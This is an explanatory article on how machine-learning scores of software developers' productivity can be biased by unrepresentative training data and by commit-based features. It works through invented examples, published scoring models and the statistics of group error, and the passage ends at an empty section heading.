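# Bias in machine-learning productivity scores trained on unrepresentative developer data

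## What is a machine-learning productivity score?

A machine-learning productivity score is a number or category that a statistical model assigns to a software developer's work, such as "3.4 out of 5", "31 hours of work" or "low performer". An employer can use it to judge the developer. The model calculates the score from the records that programming leaves in company systems, using a rule learned from past cases that people have already judged. Those judgments might be the hours an expert thought a code change deserved or the rating a manager gave. The developers whose work went into those cases, and the raters who judged it, make up the training population. If most of them are similar, the model can misjudge developers who work differently but are just as productive.

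Employers have plenty of data from which to compute these scores. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies some 700,000 workers at about 700 firms, using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics about engineering teams. Jellyfish's platform combines personnel records with data from code-storage systems such as GitHub, task trackers such as Jira, calendars, and AI coding tools. The study's data include roughly 300 million events recorded between January 2021 and March 2026.

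### From a week's work to a decision

Ruth is an invented developer who maintains the billing system of a mid-sized retailer. On Monday she reviews her colleagues' code and leaves 20 comments, one of which stops a change that would have charged some customers twice. She spends Tuesday morning helping a new hire track down a fault, and the afternoon planning how to move the billing database. On Wednesday and Thursday she builds a refund feature and makes 11 commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a program's source code, each stamped with its author and time. She submits them together as a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the code before it joins the main version. On Friday she fixes a bug with one more commit that mostly deletes code.

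Software converts the week into features, the measured inputs to the model. Ruth's team uses a setting called squash-merging, which combines the commits in a pull request into one, so the main version's history shows two commits for the week instead of twelve. It also shows 300 changed lines. The review system supplies the 20 comments. Tuesday morning appears at most as a calendar meeting, and the database plan isn't counted because it isn't code.

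Suppose the model predicts the rating, from 1 to 5, that a manager would give, and that it uses this (invented) formula:

score = 2.2 + 0.1 × commits + 0.001 × lines changed + 0.005 × review comments

Ruth gets 2.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.8. This is below her employer's threshold of 3.0, so the model flags her as a low performer. The employer might then offer her coaching, leave her off the promotion list, or put her on the list for dismissal in the next round of cuts. The same score can be used for any of these decisions, but a mistake could waste a few hours of her time in the first case and leave her without a job in the last.

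Without squash-merging, the same work would give Ruth twelve commits and a score of 3.8, comfortably above the line. A real system would use more features and average them over months, which would smooth out an odd week but not the effect of a team setting that applies every week.

### Where the weights come from

The 2.2 and the 0.1 in Ruth's formula come out of training. Her employer might start with 2,000 past performance reviews. Each is an example: a developer's features for the period, paired with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to reproduce. Here the label is the manager's rating. Fitting means searching for the weights that bring the model's scores as close as possible to the labels, and a common way to do it is to minimise the sum, over all examples, of

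(rating − score)²

Squaring the errors makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Decision trees and neural networks are more flexible than the simple formula, but they are also fitted to labeled examples.

A flexible model can also memorise its examples and then score new developers inaccurately. To check for this, the builder holds back some of the data, say 400 of the 2,000 reviews, fits the model on the other 1,600, and checks its scores against the 400. A small error on these unseen reviews is good evidence that the model has learned a pattern rather than memorised its examples. But the test only measures how well the model predicts managers' reviews, so if managers overlooked mentoring, a model that overlooks mentoring will pass. And because the 400 reviews come from the same workforce as the 1,600, the test gives no information about kinds of developer that workforce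 lacked.

Kaul, Nhu and colleagues (2024) give clear examples of real features in *SPACEX*. They mined around 100 open-source projects for commits, bug-fix commits, code churn (lines added plus lines removed), the time pull requests took to merge, and the success rate of automated builds. They could not survey thousands of developers about job satisfaction, so they ran a language model over the commit messages and used the share with a negative tone. Several of their regressions predicted churn from commits, which relates one activity count to another, and no label in the data records whether the work was good. For the satisfaction analysis, they also dropped every author with fewer than 20 commits. This is a sensible way to exclude occasional contributors, but an employer who copied it would remove people whose work produces few commits from the training data.

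### Effort, output and ratings

"Productivity" can mean at least three different things to a model, depending on the label.

One target that a score can be trained to predict is effort, measured as the hours a change should take a competent developer. Some published scoring models do this, with experts' estimates as labels. Chen and Stratton similarly used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, to check whether firms with AI tools were simply taking on bigger tasks. They found no sign of this. Another target is output, which can be measured in finished features and closed tasks or, more crudely, in lines of code and commits. The last is a manager's rating, which may reflect effort, output, and whatever else the manager noticed.

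Ruth's bug fix shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose she took six hours to find the fault and five minutes to remove it. A model of effort should credit her with about six hours, while a count of output would give her one closed task, the same as for a spelling correction. Her manager's rating would depend on whether the manager knew how hard the bug was to find. Three models, each accurate by its own test, could therefore put her in three different places in the ranking. An employer who buys one of these models and reads its scores as if they came from another will make mistakes that don't show up in any accuracy figure. Effort also differs from value, because a developer can spend forty hours of competent work on a feature that no customer wanted.

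A score that counts lines of code can rise much more than finished work does. Chen and Stratton found that lines of code rose 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23% when firms adopted AI agents, tools that carry out coding tasks with some independence. Finished work, which they measured by resolved tasks and completed projects, rose slightly, by an amount they could not distinguish from zero, and their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

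*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. About 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week, and the two answers were only weakly correlated (0.34). The researchers then used 11 interviews to identify six factors that a fuller measure should cover: self-sufficiency, frustration and mental load, task completion, ease of peer review, technical expertise, and ownership of the work. The study covered only one company and examined how the tool affects productivity, not how to rank the people using it. Still, a commit log seems unlikely to capture growing expertise or a sense of ownership.

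### Why commits measure the work badly

Mentoring, design and review have always left few traces, as on Ruth's Monday and Tuesday, but now the traces of coding itself have become harder to interpret. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, list four assumptions behind decades of software measurement: that a commit is a single unit of work, that a human made it, that nobody rewrites the history afterwards, and that each author has one stable identity. All four are now regularly false. For example, a developer who commits under two email addresses can look like two developers who each do less work.

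Squash-merging breaks the first assumption, and Ruth's trouble with it is common. Bock and colleagues studied eight well-known projects that squash-merge at least some of the time and found that 35% to 65% of merged pull requests contained more than one commit. The share of large public projects with at least one squash-merged commit rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025. Some projects require squash-merging, some forbid it, and many leave it to the individual, so differences in commit counts between teams may reflect their merge settings.

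You usually can't tell from a commit whether AI wrote the code. When a developer accepts a function from Copilot and commits it, the record looks the same as if she had typed it herself. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). For the wider industry there are only developers' own estimates. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. The result was 47% of all new code, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). The software company Sonar got 42% for 2025 from 1,149 respondents, but its question also covered code that AI had "significantly assisted".

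The amount of code a team produces therefore no longer tracks how much work its people do. One organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and could not say what the increase was worth. The practitioner who described this would use code volume as a warning sign, but not to manage anyone's performance. The size of the increase also depends on which AI tools a team uses and has used before. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77% in projects whose first AI tool was an agent. In projects that already had an AI assistant in their code editor, neither clearly changed after they adopted an agent. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%.

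A productivity model fitted to reviews from 2023 has weights from a time when a commit took more human effort, so it will now overrate whoever generates the most code. Somebody else has to check that code. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Ruth's Monday reviews are taking longer too, but her formula adds only 0.005 points per comment.

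### How many employers do this

Nobody seems to have counted how many employers score developers with a trained model. Surveys of related practices give very different figures, largely because their questions and respondents differ.

SHRM, the American association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% worked in organisations that use AI in HR. (Its report gives the sample size as 1,908 in the text and 1,722 in the note on method.) Far fewer use it in performance reviews. SHRM reports that 9% of HR professionals use AI to help managers word feedback, 6% to analyse patterns in ratings and goals, 4% to prepare the meetings where managers settle ratings, and 3% to spot people who may be ready for promotion, which is the use closest to a productivity score.

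Surveys of managers give higher figures. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026 that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by the company Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The highest figures come from HiBob, which sells HR software, with AI informing performance ratings (64%), promotions (51%) and redundancies (42%), according to The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026). Some of HiBob's results cover only HR professionals who already use AI for such decisions, so they don't represent employers in general.

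The broadest comparison between countries is the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which uses a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers. The survey covered software that sets targets, rewards or sanctions performance, or keeps a leaderboard. Average adoption of these evaluation tools was 90% in the United States, 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. Much of this software need not involve AI; a spreadsheet-like leaderboard would qualify. Estimates within Europe also depend on what is measured. EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, cites one survey in which algorithmic management affects 42.3% of workers and another in which 14.5% of firms use it.

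The SHRM figures are probably the best guide to AI in formal reviews, and they are low. They may also miss the relevant software, since an engineering department can buy an analytics platform without much involvement from HR. Individual cases of automatic scoring exist outside programming. Reworked, a trade publication, describes a company whose AI analyses every customer-support ticket every day and scores how the employee handled it. Managers used to read only a portion of the tickets.

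### Protected attributes, proxies and label bias

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is a feature that can stand in for a protected attribute because it carries information about it. For example, a five-month gap in someone's commits may point to parental leave and so, in many workforces, to sex. Label bias is a systematic difference between groups in how raters judge equal work, which a model learns when it is trained on their ratings. If Ruth's managers rated women half a point below men for work of the same quality, fitting the model could assign part of that half point to any feature that differed between the two groups. Testing on the 400 held-back reviews would then make the biased scores look accurate, because the same managers wrote those reviews.

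## Whose work and whose judgement are the models trained on?

In the invented example, Ruth's employer trained its model on its own managers' reviews, so it could look up who wrote them. An employer who buys a ready-made model may have no record of whose work or judgement it was trained on. Two research teams have published enough about their scoring models to show what kinds of people they were trained on. One model learned from the habits of about 20,000 open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use, and the other learned from ten experts who examined 70 commits. Both models predict effort in hours, and neither team reported the gender, age or country of anyone involved.

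### Coding hours from timestamps

In *The standard coder*, Wright and Ziegler (2019) set out to measure how much work a code change takes. They worked at Semmle, a code-analysis company in Oxford, and used about 500,000 commits from some 5,000 open-source projects. For labels, they had only the time of each commit rather than expert estimates, and commit times are a poor record of working time. If a developer commits at 5 pm on Friday and again at 10 am on Monday, 65 hours have passed, but she may have spent only one of them coding.

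They first estimated how much of each gap between commits the developer spent coding. They assumed that in any minute a developer is either coding or not, and that she can commit only while coding. For each developer they fitted three probabilities per minute: that she starts coding, that she stops, and that she commits if she is coding. The first two vary with the time of day and the day of the week, so the model can fit someone who never works weekends or codes mostly at night. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, because it infers a hidden state (coding or not) from visible events (commits). To estimate the coding time between two commits, they added up the probability of coding in each minute. If the probability is 0.9 for 60 minutes and 0.25 for another 120, the estimate is 54 + 30 = 84 minutes.

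Nobody knew the true hours, so Wright and Ziegler tested this step on simulated developers who worked nine to five on weekdays. The estimates had a correlation of roughly 0.7 with the simulated coding times when there were at least 100 commits. Wright and Ziegler also simulated developers who swapped their morning and afternoon habits halfway through. The model needed 8 to 13 weeks of data on each side of the change to detect two schedules. With less data, it applied the average of the two throughout. If an employer used this step on somebody who had just returned from leave with new hours, the estimates might be poor for two or three months.

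A later method assumes a normal work rhythm more explicitly. *Model Contribution Rate Theory* (2024) calls commits that deviate from normal work patterns "anti-model" and estimates their hours with an imputed rate of work. A parent who codes in short bursts around school hours might produce many such commits.

In their second step, Wright and Ziegler trained a neural network on 103,000 changes to Java programs to predict coding time from the words and symbols that a change adds or removes. The result is the "standard coder", an imaginary average developer whose hours are the unit of effort. One change in the paper, which deletes two lines and adds eight, comes to 0.123 standard coding hours, or a little over seven minutes.

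The researchers found that a weight of −0.005 for each deleted line best matched coding time, compared with 1 for an added line. Ruth's six-hour bug fix, which mostly deleted code, would therefore probably earn her almost no credit.

### What the R² of 0.99 measures

Wright and Ziegler report an R² of 0.99 for the standard coder. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and here it describes averages. The researchers took held-back changes made within an hour of the previous commit, sorted them by predicted time into 250 bins of about 4,800 each, and compared each bin's average prediction with its average actual time. (That makes 1.2 million examples, more than the 500,000 commits in the dataset, and Wright and Ziegler do not explain the difference.) They write that they neither expected nor needed the model to be accurate for individual changes.

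Averaging removes nearly all the noise. Suppose the actual times in one bin scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The average of 4,800 such times would scatter by only

15 / √4,800 ≈ 0.22 minutes,

or 13 seconds. The bins would line up almost perfectly, even though the prediction for a single commit could easily be wrong by a quarter of an hour, which is a lot when every gap is shorter than an hour.

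For single commits, Wright and Ziegler report a rank correlation of 0.39 between the prediction and the estimated coding time. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the model put all the commits in the right order, and 0 would mean that its order was no better than chance. The model does better than counting added lines (0.19), but a correlation of 0.39 is weak grounds for judging a developer's week. Summing predictions over several months would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help a developer who specialises in hard bugs with small fixes, because the model's errors on her commits would all be in the same direction.

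The model does better on whole projects. Across 108 open-source Java projects, the average coding time per commit correlated at 0.80 with the average size that the standard coder assigned. This comparison covered only projects with more than 500 test commits from their main contributors, so it provides little evidence about occasional contributors.

Wright and Ziegler call their measure "in principle, maximally unbiased" because it rests on the behaviour of a large community and not on a researcher's assumptions. It does avoid one kind of bias, since nobody decided in advance which kinds of code should count as hard. But the community's size doesn't make it representative, because adding more developers of the same kind only makes the average more precise for that kind. They acknowledge relying on the assumption that their projects, which were popular ones, represent software development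 in general. They also warn that the data would be considerably biased if many developers switched between pieces of work without committing in between.

### Seventy commits and ten raters

The second model comes from *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024), by Yegor Denisov-Blanch of Stanford University and three colleagues. They used LinkedIn to invite companies to connect their code repositories, and 108 organisations did so, providing 1.73 million commits by 50,935 contributors. The researchers used almost all of this data only to measure the typical spread of commit sizes. They then picked 70 Java commits by 18 developers to match that spread, but didn't match the developers on any characteristic.

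Roughly five in six of the 70 commits came from private repositories. In the AI Engineer talk *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), Denisov-Blanch explained that he prefers these because people may work on a public project only at weekends or occasionally. If he is right, the same concern applies to the standard coder, which was trained only on public projects.

Ten Java experts judged the commits over 14 weeks. Each opened a link to the commit, read the change in context and answered seven questions, which makes 70 × 10 × 7 = 4,900 answers. Their average answers were the labels. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and its features describe the code itself: lines changed, complexity, how strongly the parts depend on each other, and so on. These are the results for each question:

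| Question | Agreement among raters | Model's correlation with the average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours to implement it, including debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Author's level of experience | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Structure, compared with the other commits | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Structure, compared with the best code the rater has seen | 0.51 | 0.72 |

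The model predicted hours well, difficulty fairly well, and maintainability badly. Its correlation of 0.30 for maintainability accounts for only 9% of the variation. An employer who uses it gets a measure of effort but learns little about how easy the code will be to maintain.

The agreement figures need some care, because they describe the average of ten raters, and averages agree better than individuals do. If R is the agreement for a panel of ten, the agreement for one rater is

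R / (10 − 9R).

For coding time, this gives 0.81 / (10 − 7.29) ≈ 0.30. Two panels of similar experts would produce similar averages, but two individual experts would often disagree. In his AI Engineer talk, Denisov-Blanch said that one expert agrees with another when both look at the same code, but the published figures only really support this for panel averages.

The ten raters were three managers, three senior engineers, two executives, a director and a vice president. They had between 11 and 24 years of experience and worked in teams ranging from under ten people to several hundred. The table of raters doesn't list gender, age or country. Dmitry Kudryavtsev, a developer who criticised the study in yieldcode.blog's *Ghost Engineers*, objected that only three of the ten were working engineers and doubted that a vice president with 24 years of experience still writes code. That may be unfair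 to some of the managers, especially those with small teams. But the label for hours is each rater's estimate of how long the work would take *them*, so it matters how recently they did such work. No junior developer took part, so the model was not trained on how long a junior would need.

### The test reused the same commits

The Stanford researchers held back raters, rather than commits, for testing. They trained the model on nine raters' answers, tested it against the tenth's, and repeated this for each rater. Slides by Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch (2024), in *Ongoing Research on Software Engineering Productivity*, describe the same procedure, with ten repetitions.

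So the model had already trained on every commit in the test, with nine expert answers attached. A lookup table that stored the average of those nine answers, with no information about code, would also do well. The weak result for maintainability suggests that the model wasn't just memorising, because a lookup table would have done better there. Still, the correlations of 0.82 and 0.86 don't measure how well the model does on a new commit, let alone a new author. To test that, the researchers could have trained on 17 authors and tested on the eighteenth, holding out each author in turn.

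The results for the two questions about structure suggest that the reuse made a difference. The raters agreed only moderately on structure, so their average ratings are noisy, and the researchers themselves call them unreliable. Even a perfect judge of structure who had never seen the ratings could expect a correlation of only about √0.5, or 0.71, with those averages. The model reached 0.70 and 0.72. It was so weak on maintainability that it seems unlikely to judge structure almost perfectly. It probably learned some of this panel's quirks on these 70 commits, though with so few commits the result could also be luck.

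The most detailed outside critique comes from BlueOptima, a competitor that sells its own productivity scores and gives the methods behind them only to paying customers. Its *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”* makes the good point that the raters could all be wrong even if they agree, since nobody compared their estimates with recorded working time. The company also complains that the Stanford paper leaves out the exact features and the method for choosing the 70 commits. Other parts of the review are weaker, such as its attack on a four-level classification of automated commits that doesn't appear in the paper.

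### From 18 authors to 120,000 engineers

The project has since grown to reach more than 600 organisations and 120,000 engineers, according to its website, Stanford University's *Software Engineering Productivity Research*. The site offers companies with at least 50 engineers "transparency into the performance of every team". Denisov-Blanch has also co-founded a company, P10Y, to sell related measurement techniques, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Yegor Denisov-Blanch*.

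The project has analysed the work of 120,000 people, but experts have not judged the work of all of them, and scoring more engineers does not broaden the expert labels. The number of labels may also have grown. In a later talk, AI Engineer's *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (2025), Denisov-Blanch described several panels of 10 to 15 experts and "millions" of evaluations. In his slides for *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (2025), he mentions significant improvements in correlation since the paper, but gives only one overall figure, above 0.85.

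If the labels really number in the millions, the limits of the 70 commits may no longer apply. The original panel took 14 weeks to produce 4,900 answers, so a million would take about 200 such panels. Neither the talk nor the slides describe the new raters or the developers whose commits they judged. Until the team publishes that information, the 18 authors and ten raters are the only training population that outsiders can examine.

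Newer labels would also have to account for AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Denisov-Blanch co-authored, studied 802 developers at a software company. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026. An expert can still estimate how long such a change would take to write by hand, but an employer can no longer infer from that estimate how long the developer worked.

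### The dispute over "ghost engineers"

In late 2024 Denisov-Blanch wrote on Twitter that about 9.5% of the more than 50,000 engineers in his data "do virtually nothing". He called them ghost engineers, meaning people whose output is less than a tenth of the median engineer's. He added that companies could lay off tens of thousands of engineers and save billions, as 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?* reported. According to figures repeated in Kudryavtsev's post on yieldcode.blog, 14% of fully remote engineers and 6% of those in the office were ghost engineers, and about 58% of ghost engineers made fewer than three commits a month, while the rest made trivial changes, such as deleting a line.

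Kudryavtsev's main objection is that some of the most useful engineering produces no commits. He once spent weeks on a design so detailed that two teams could build from it in parallel, and he has trained interviewers and mentored new colleagues, all without producing a line of code.

Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media that his team accounts for such cases by taking the names to the company, which looks into what each person does. Sometimes the company replies that the person is fine, and the team excludes them; at other times the company is very surprised. This check is sensible, but it depends on managers knowing about work that the repository doesn't show, and the article has no count of the people cleared. When 404 Media asked whether companies had used the algorithm to decide on layoffs, Denisov-Blanch said privacy agreements prevented him from commenting.

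Others doubted the evidence altogether. *Engagement* (2024), a post on the blog third-bit.com, called the study "junk" and accused Denisov-Blanch of dodging questions about his methods and refusing to share data. The Stanford paper does offer university researchers access to the model for testing. They would be able to score their own commits, but access to the model wouldn't give them the data on the engineers behind the 9.5% figure.

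Even a model that judged commits perfectly could not establish whether engineers with few commits are working, because someone who spends the month in design meetings has no commits to judge. The published test covered only the model's ability to estimate the hours behind a commit. It is quite believable that a tenth of the engineers at these companies contribute hardly any code, but nobody has published evidence that they also do little other work. Denisov-Blanch repeated in his 2025 talk that these people "basically do no work", although his AI Engineer profile describes the finding as specific to his methodology and sample.

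### Who writes code

Neither team described its developers, so the next best evidence is data on who writes code in general, and that data varies widely by source.

Developer surveys can underrepresent some countries. About 36 million developers joined GitHub in 2025, and 5.2 million of them (14%) were in India, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026). But in State of CSS's *Demographics* (2026), from a survey of web developers, only 43 of the roughly 3,500 people who gave a country lived in India, about 1%, compared with 709 in the United States. Part of the gap arises because not everyone with a GitHub account is a professional developer. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* (undated) estimates that India has about 2.6 million software developers, half the number who joined GitHub from India in 2025. Even so, a model trained on people like the State of CSS respondents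 would learn almost nothing from Indian developers.

Age figures also vary. In State of JS's *Demographics* (2025), which covers users of the programming language JavaScript, 76% of respondents were under 40 and 5% were 50 or older. In the State of CSS survey, the figures were 60% and 11%. The ages of web developers can't have changed that much in a year, so the two surveys must have reached different people. JetBrains estimates that about two thirds of developers in India are under 30 and only 1% are 50 or older.

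The clearest figure on gender in open source dates from 2017, when a GitHub survey with 5,500 responses found that 95% of contributors were men and 3% were women, as CIO Dive reported. More recent work suggests that men still dominate. *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025) examined 5,274 commits to 192 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Most of the committers were men, and bots made more commits than women did.

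Women seem to be better represented in companies than in open-source projects. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports on 447 Microsoft engineers who took part in a code-review experiment in late 2025. Of these, 75.6% were men and 18.6% were women, and the rest gave no answer. This is only one company, but the figures suggest that a model trained on open-source code could be applied to a workforce where the share of women is several times higher than in its training data.

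Survey organisers know that their samples are skewed, and some try to correct for it. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) uses answers from 24,534 developers, balanced by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. The company's baseline was people it reached through advertisements and referrals, who are less likely to be its customers, and it collected at least 300 such responses per region. It still warns that JetBrains users may have been more likely to respond. Neither scoring team reports a comparable adjustment for who wrote its code.

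A commit carries a name and an email address but not the author's gender, so researchers who study public code often guess gender from first names. Many names belong to both men and women, Chinese names in Latin letters lose the characters that often indicate gender, and an account name like "bluefox42" doesn't indicate gender. Guessing this way also leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

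When women are rare, even a fairly accurate guess at gender can label more men than women as women. Suppose 3% of 10,000 accounts belong to women, and the guess is right 95% of the time for both sexes. It would correctly identify 285 of the 300 women, but it would also label 485 of the 9,700 men as women. The researcher would report 7.7% women instead of 3%, and 63% of the "women" would be men, so a comparison of women's and men's scores using these labels would mostly compare men with men.

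The Stanford sample is small enough to have missed women altogether. Take 10% as a round figure for the share of women, between the open-source and Microsoft figures. The probability that 18 authors drawn at random include no women is

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15,

or 15%. The probability of at most one woman is 45%, and a panel of ten raters would have no women 35% of the time. With the 3% from GitHub's survey, the chance of 18 authors without a woman rises to 58%. The real authors weren't a random draw, since their companies volunteered, so the true odds could be better or worse. And because the 70 commits work out at about four per author, even two women would have supplied only eight or so, too few to tell whether the model misjudges women's work more often than men's.

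## How does a narrow training sample produce wrong scores for other groups?

A model trained on few or no women may still score women's work correctly, depending on how their work shows up in the features and how fitting treats a small group. Fitting minimises the total squared error, and most of that error usually comes from the group with the most examples. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 reviews at Ruth's company are of one kind of developer and 100 are of another. A change in the weights that cuts the squared error by 0.1 for each of the 1,900 lowers the total by 190. If the same change adds 1.8 for each of the other 100, it raises the total by only 180, so fitting can still reduce the total error by making the change.

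### One line for two groups

Take an invented company with two groups of developers. Those in group A commit after every small step, and their output is 2 × commits. Those in group B save up their work and make fewer, larger commits, so their output is 4 × commits. Both groups have the same spread of output, so neither is more productive, and the labels record output perfectly. The model sees only the number of commits and fits a straight line through zero:

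score = w × commits

The least-squares value of w is the sum of commits × output over all developers, divided by the sum of commits². This works out as an average of 2 and 4 in which each developer's weight is the square of her commits. For the same output, a B developer makes half as many commits as an A developer, so she gets a quarter of the weight. If 95% of the training population is in group A, then

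w = (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × ¼ × 4) / (0.95 + 0.05 × ¼) ≈ 2.03.

Group B makes up 5% of the developers but has 1.3% of the influence on the slope, w. If the two groups were the same size, group B would have 20% of the influence and w would be 2.4. The table gives the scores of two developers, one from each group, who both have a true output of 20. The developer from group A made 10 commits, and the developer from group B made 5.

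| Share of group A in the training data | w | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 95% | 2.03 | 20.3 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 2.40 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 40.0 | 20.0 |

In every row, the B developer scores half as much as the A developer for the same work. Balancing the data raises her score from 10.1 to 12, still far short of 20, and also inflates the A developer's score by 4 points. An employer who flags the lowest-scoring tenth of the company would flag the same people whichever model it used, because the ranking depends only on commits. The training mix can matter if the employer uses a fixed threshold instead. A threshold of 11 would flag the B developer under the 95% model but not under the balanced one, while a threshold of 15 would flag her under both.

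So balanced data alone does not cure the error. A better feature would. Suppose commits average 50 lines in group A and 100 in group B. Both developers then wrote 500 lines, and score = 0.04 × lines is right for everyone. (Real lines of code have faults of their own, as Ruth's bug fix showed.)

With that feature, a sample from group A alone could produce the right rule, but it might not. In such a sample, lines are always 50 × commits, so 2 × commits and 0.04 × lines fit equally well. So does a mixture, 1 × commits + 0.02 × lines, which would give the B developer 15. Adding even a handful of B developers would identify the right rule here, because only 0.04 × lines fits them too. In real data, where output varies for many other reasons, a handful would identify the rule only roughly.

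### Different causes of a wrong score

The B developers' scores are wrong because the same output produces different records. A company can often fix this kind of error because it usually has the missing information. Ruth's employer could count commits before squash-merging combines them, or give the model each team's merge setting. Giving the model group membership would also work in this example, but doing so with a protected attribute raises separate legal and fairness questions.

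Other work, like most of what Ruth did on Tuesday, leaves no record. Suppose that mentoring and design make up 10% of output in group A and 30% in group B. With a true output of 20 units, an A developer would have 18 units of recorded coding and a B developer would have 14. A model trained almost entirely on group A learns to multiply recorded coding by about 1.11, so it scores the B developer at 15.6 instead of 20. Adding thousands of B developers to the training data would not fix this, because a B developer with an output of 20 and an A developer with an output of 15.6 would both have 14 units of recorded coding and identical features. Telling them apart requires recording work such as mentoring.

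A small group can also suffer from plain bad luck in the sample. Say the model has to learn from the ratings how much credit a certain kind of work deserves, and only group B does that work. Single ratings scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average of n ratings then has a typical error of

0.8 / √n,

which is 0.4 for 4 ratings, 0.08 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,900. Halving the error takes four times as many ratings. An error of this kind is as likely to help the group as to hurt it, but that is little comfort once the company has trained its model. It has one model and uses it on everyone, so all the B developers get the same mistake every quarter until someone retrains it.

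Finally, some developers are unlike anybody in the data. Ruth's formula came from reviews of people who made perhaps 2 to 20 commits a week. A colleague who now directs several AI agents might make 40, and the formula gives her at least 2.2 + 4.0 = 6.2 on a scale that ends at 5. A random forest, the type of model in the Stanford study, fails differently. It averages labels from its training data, so it can't predict more than the highest label in that data, however large the new job is. In both cases the model is scoring work outside the range of its training data, and testing it on the held-back reviews can't reveal the error.

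### Splitting a group's error into bias, variance and noise

Since each cause needs a different repair, it helps to know how much each contributes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts:

error = bias + variance + noise

Bias, variance and noise have technical meanings here. If we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, *bias* is the gap between the models' average prediction and the best possible prediction. *Variance* is how much the models' predictions differ from one another. *Noise* is how far the true answers scatter around the best possible prediction. For squared error, each part is an average squared distance.

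The balanced version of the commit example gives the B developer 12 when the best prediction is 20, so her bias is 8² = 64. Now make the example less tidy. Suppose that models from different samples vary with a standard deviation of 3, and real output scatters around the best prediction with a standard deviation of 4. Her expected squared error is

64 + 9 + 16 = 89.

Four times as much data with the same mix of developers would cut the variance from 9 to about 2.25, but the total would only fall from 89 to just over 82. An employer who saw only the total might well spend money on more data.

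In this method, the best possible prediction can use group membership as well as the features, so the commit example counts as bias even though the model could not tell the groups apart. If the model must not see group membership, the employer needs a new feature, much as it would with noise. Chen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model when bias differs between groups, more examples when variance differs, and new variables when noise differs. They also prove that when noise differs, no model can have equal expected errors in both groups unless it is given more information or is deliberately made less accurate for some people by adding bias or variance.

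They tried this on three datasets, none of them about programmers. One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned over $50,000, without giving the model the person's sex. Among people who earned that much, the model missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men, although the figure for women is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The gap between the sexes shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which suggests that variance caused part of it. Extrapolating to unlimited data still left a gap of about four percentage points.

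Part of the remaining gap was concentrated among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The researchers suspect that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and suggest dividing the category more finely. A productivity model could have the same problem with a job title like "senior engineer" if the title covers both people who code all day and people who mostly review.

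Another task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the sample and Hispanic patients 3.4%, yet error was lowest for Hispanic patients and highest for patients recorded as "Other". A group's share of the training data is therefore not enough to infer a model's error for that group, because some groups are harder to predict with the available features.

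More data seemed most likely to help with the third task, predicting a reader's rating of a book from the text of the review. The squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could eliminate the difference.

In early tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error for both groups compared with one shared model, because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's. The method also assumes the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis.

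### What happens as a group's share grows

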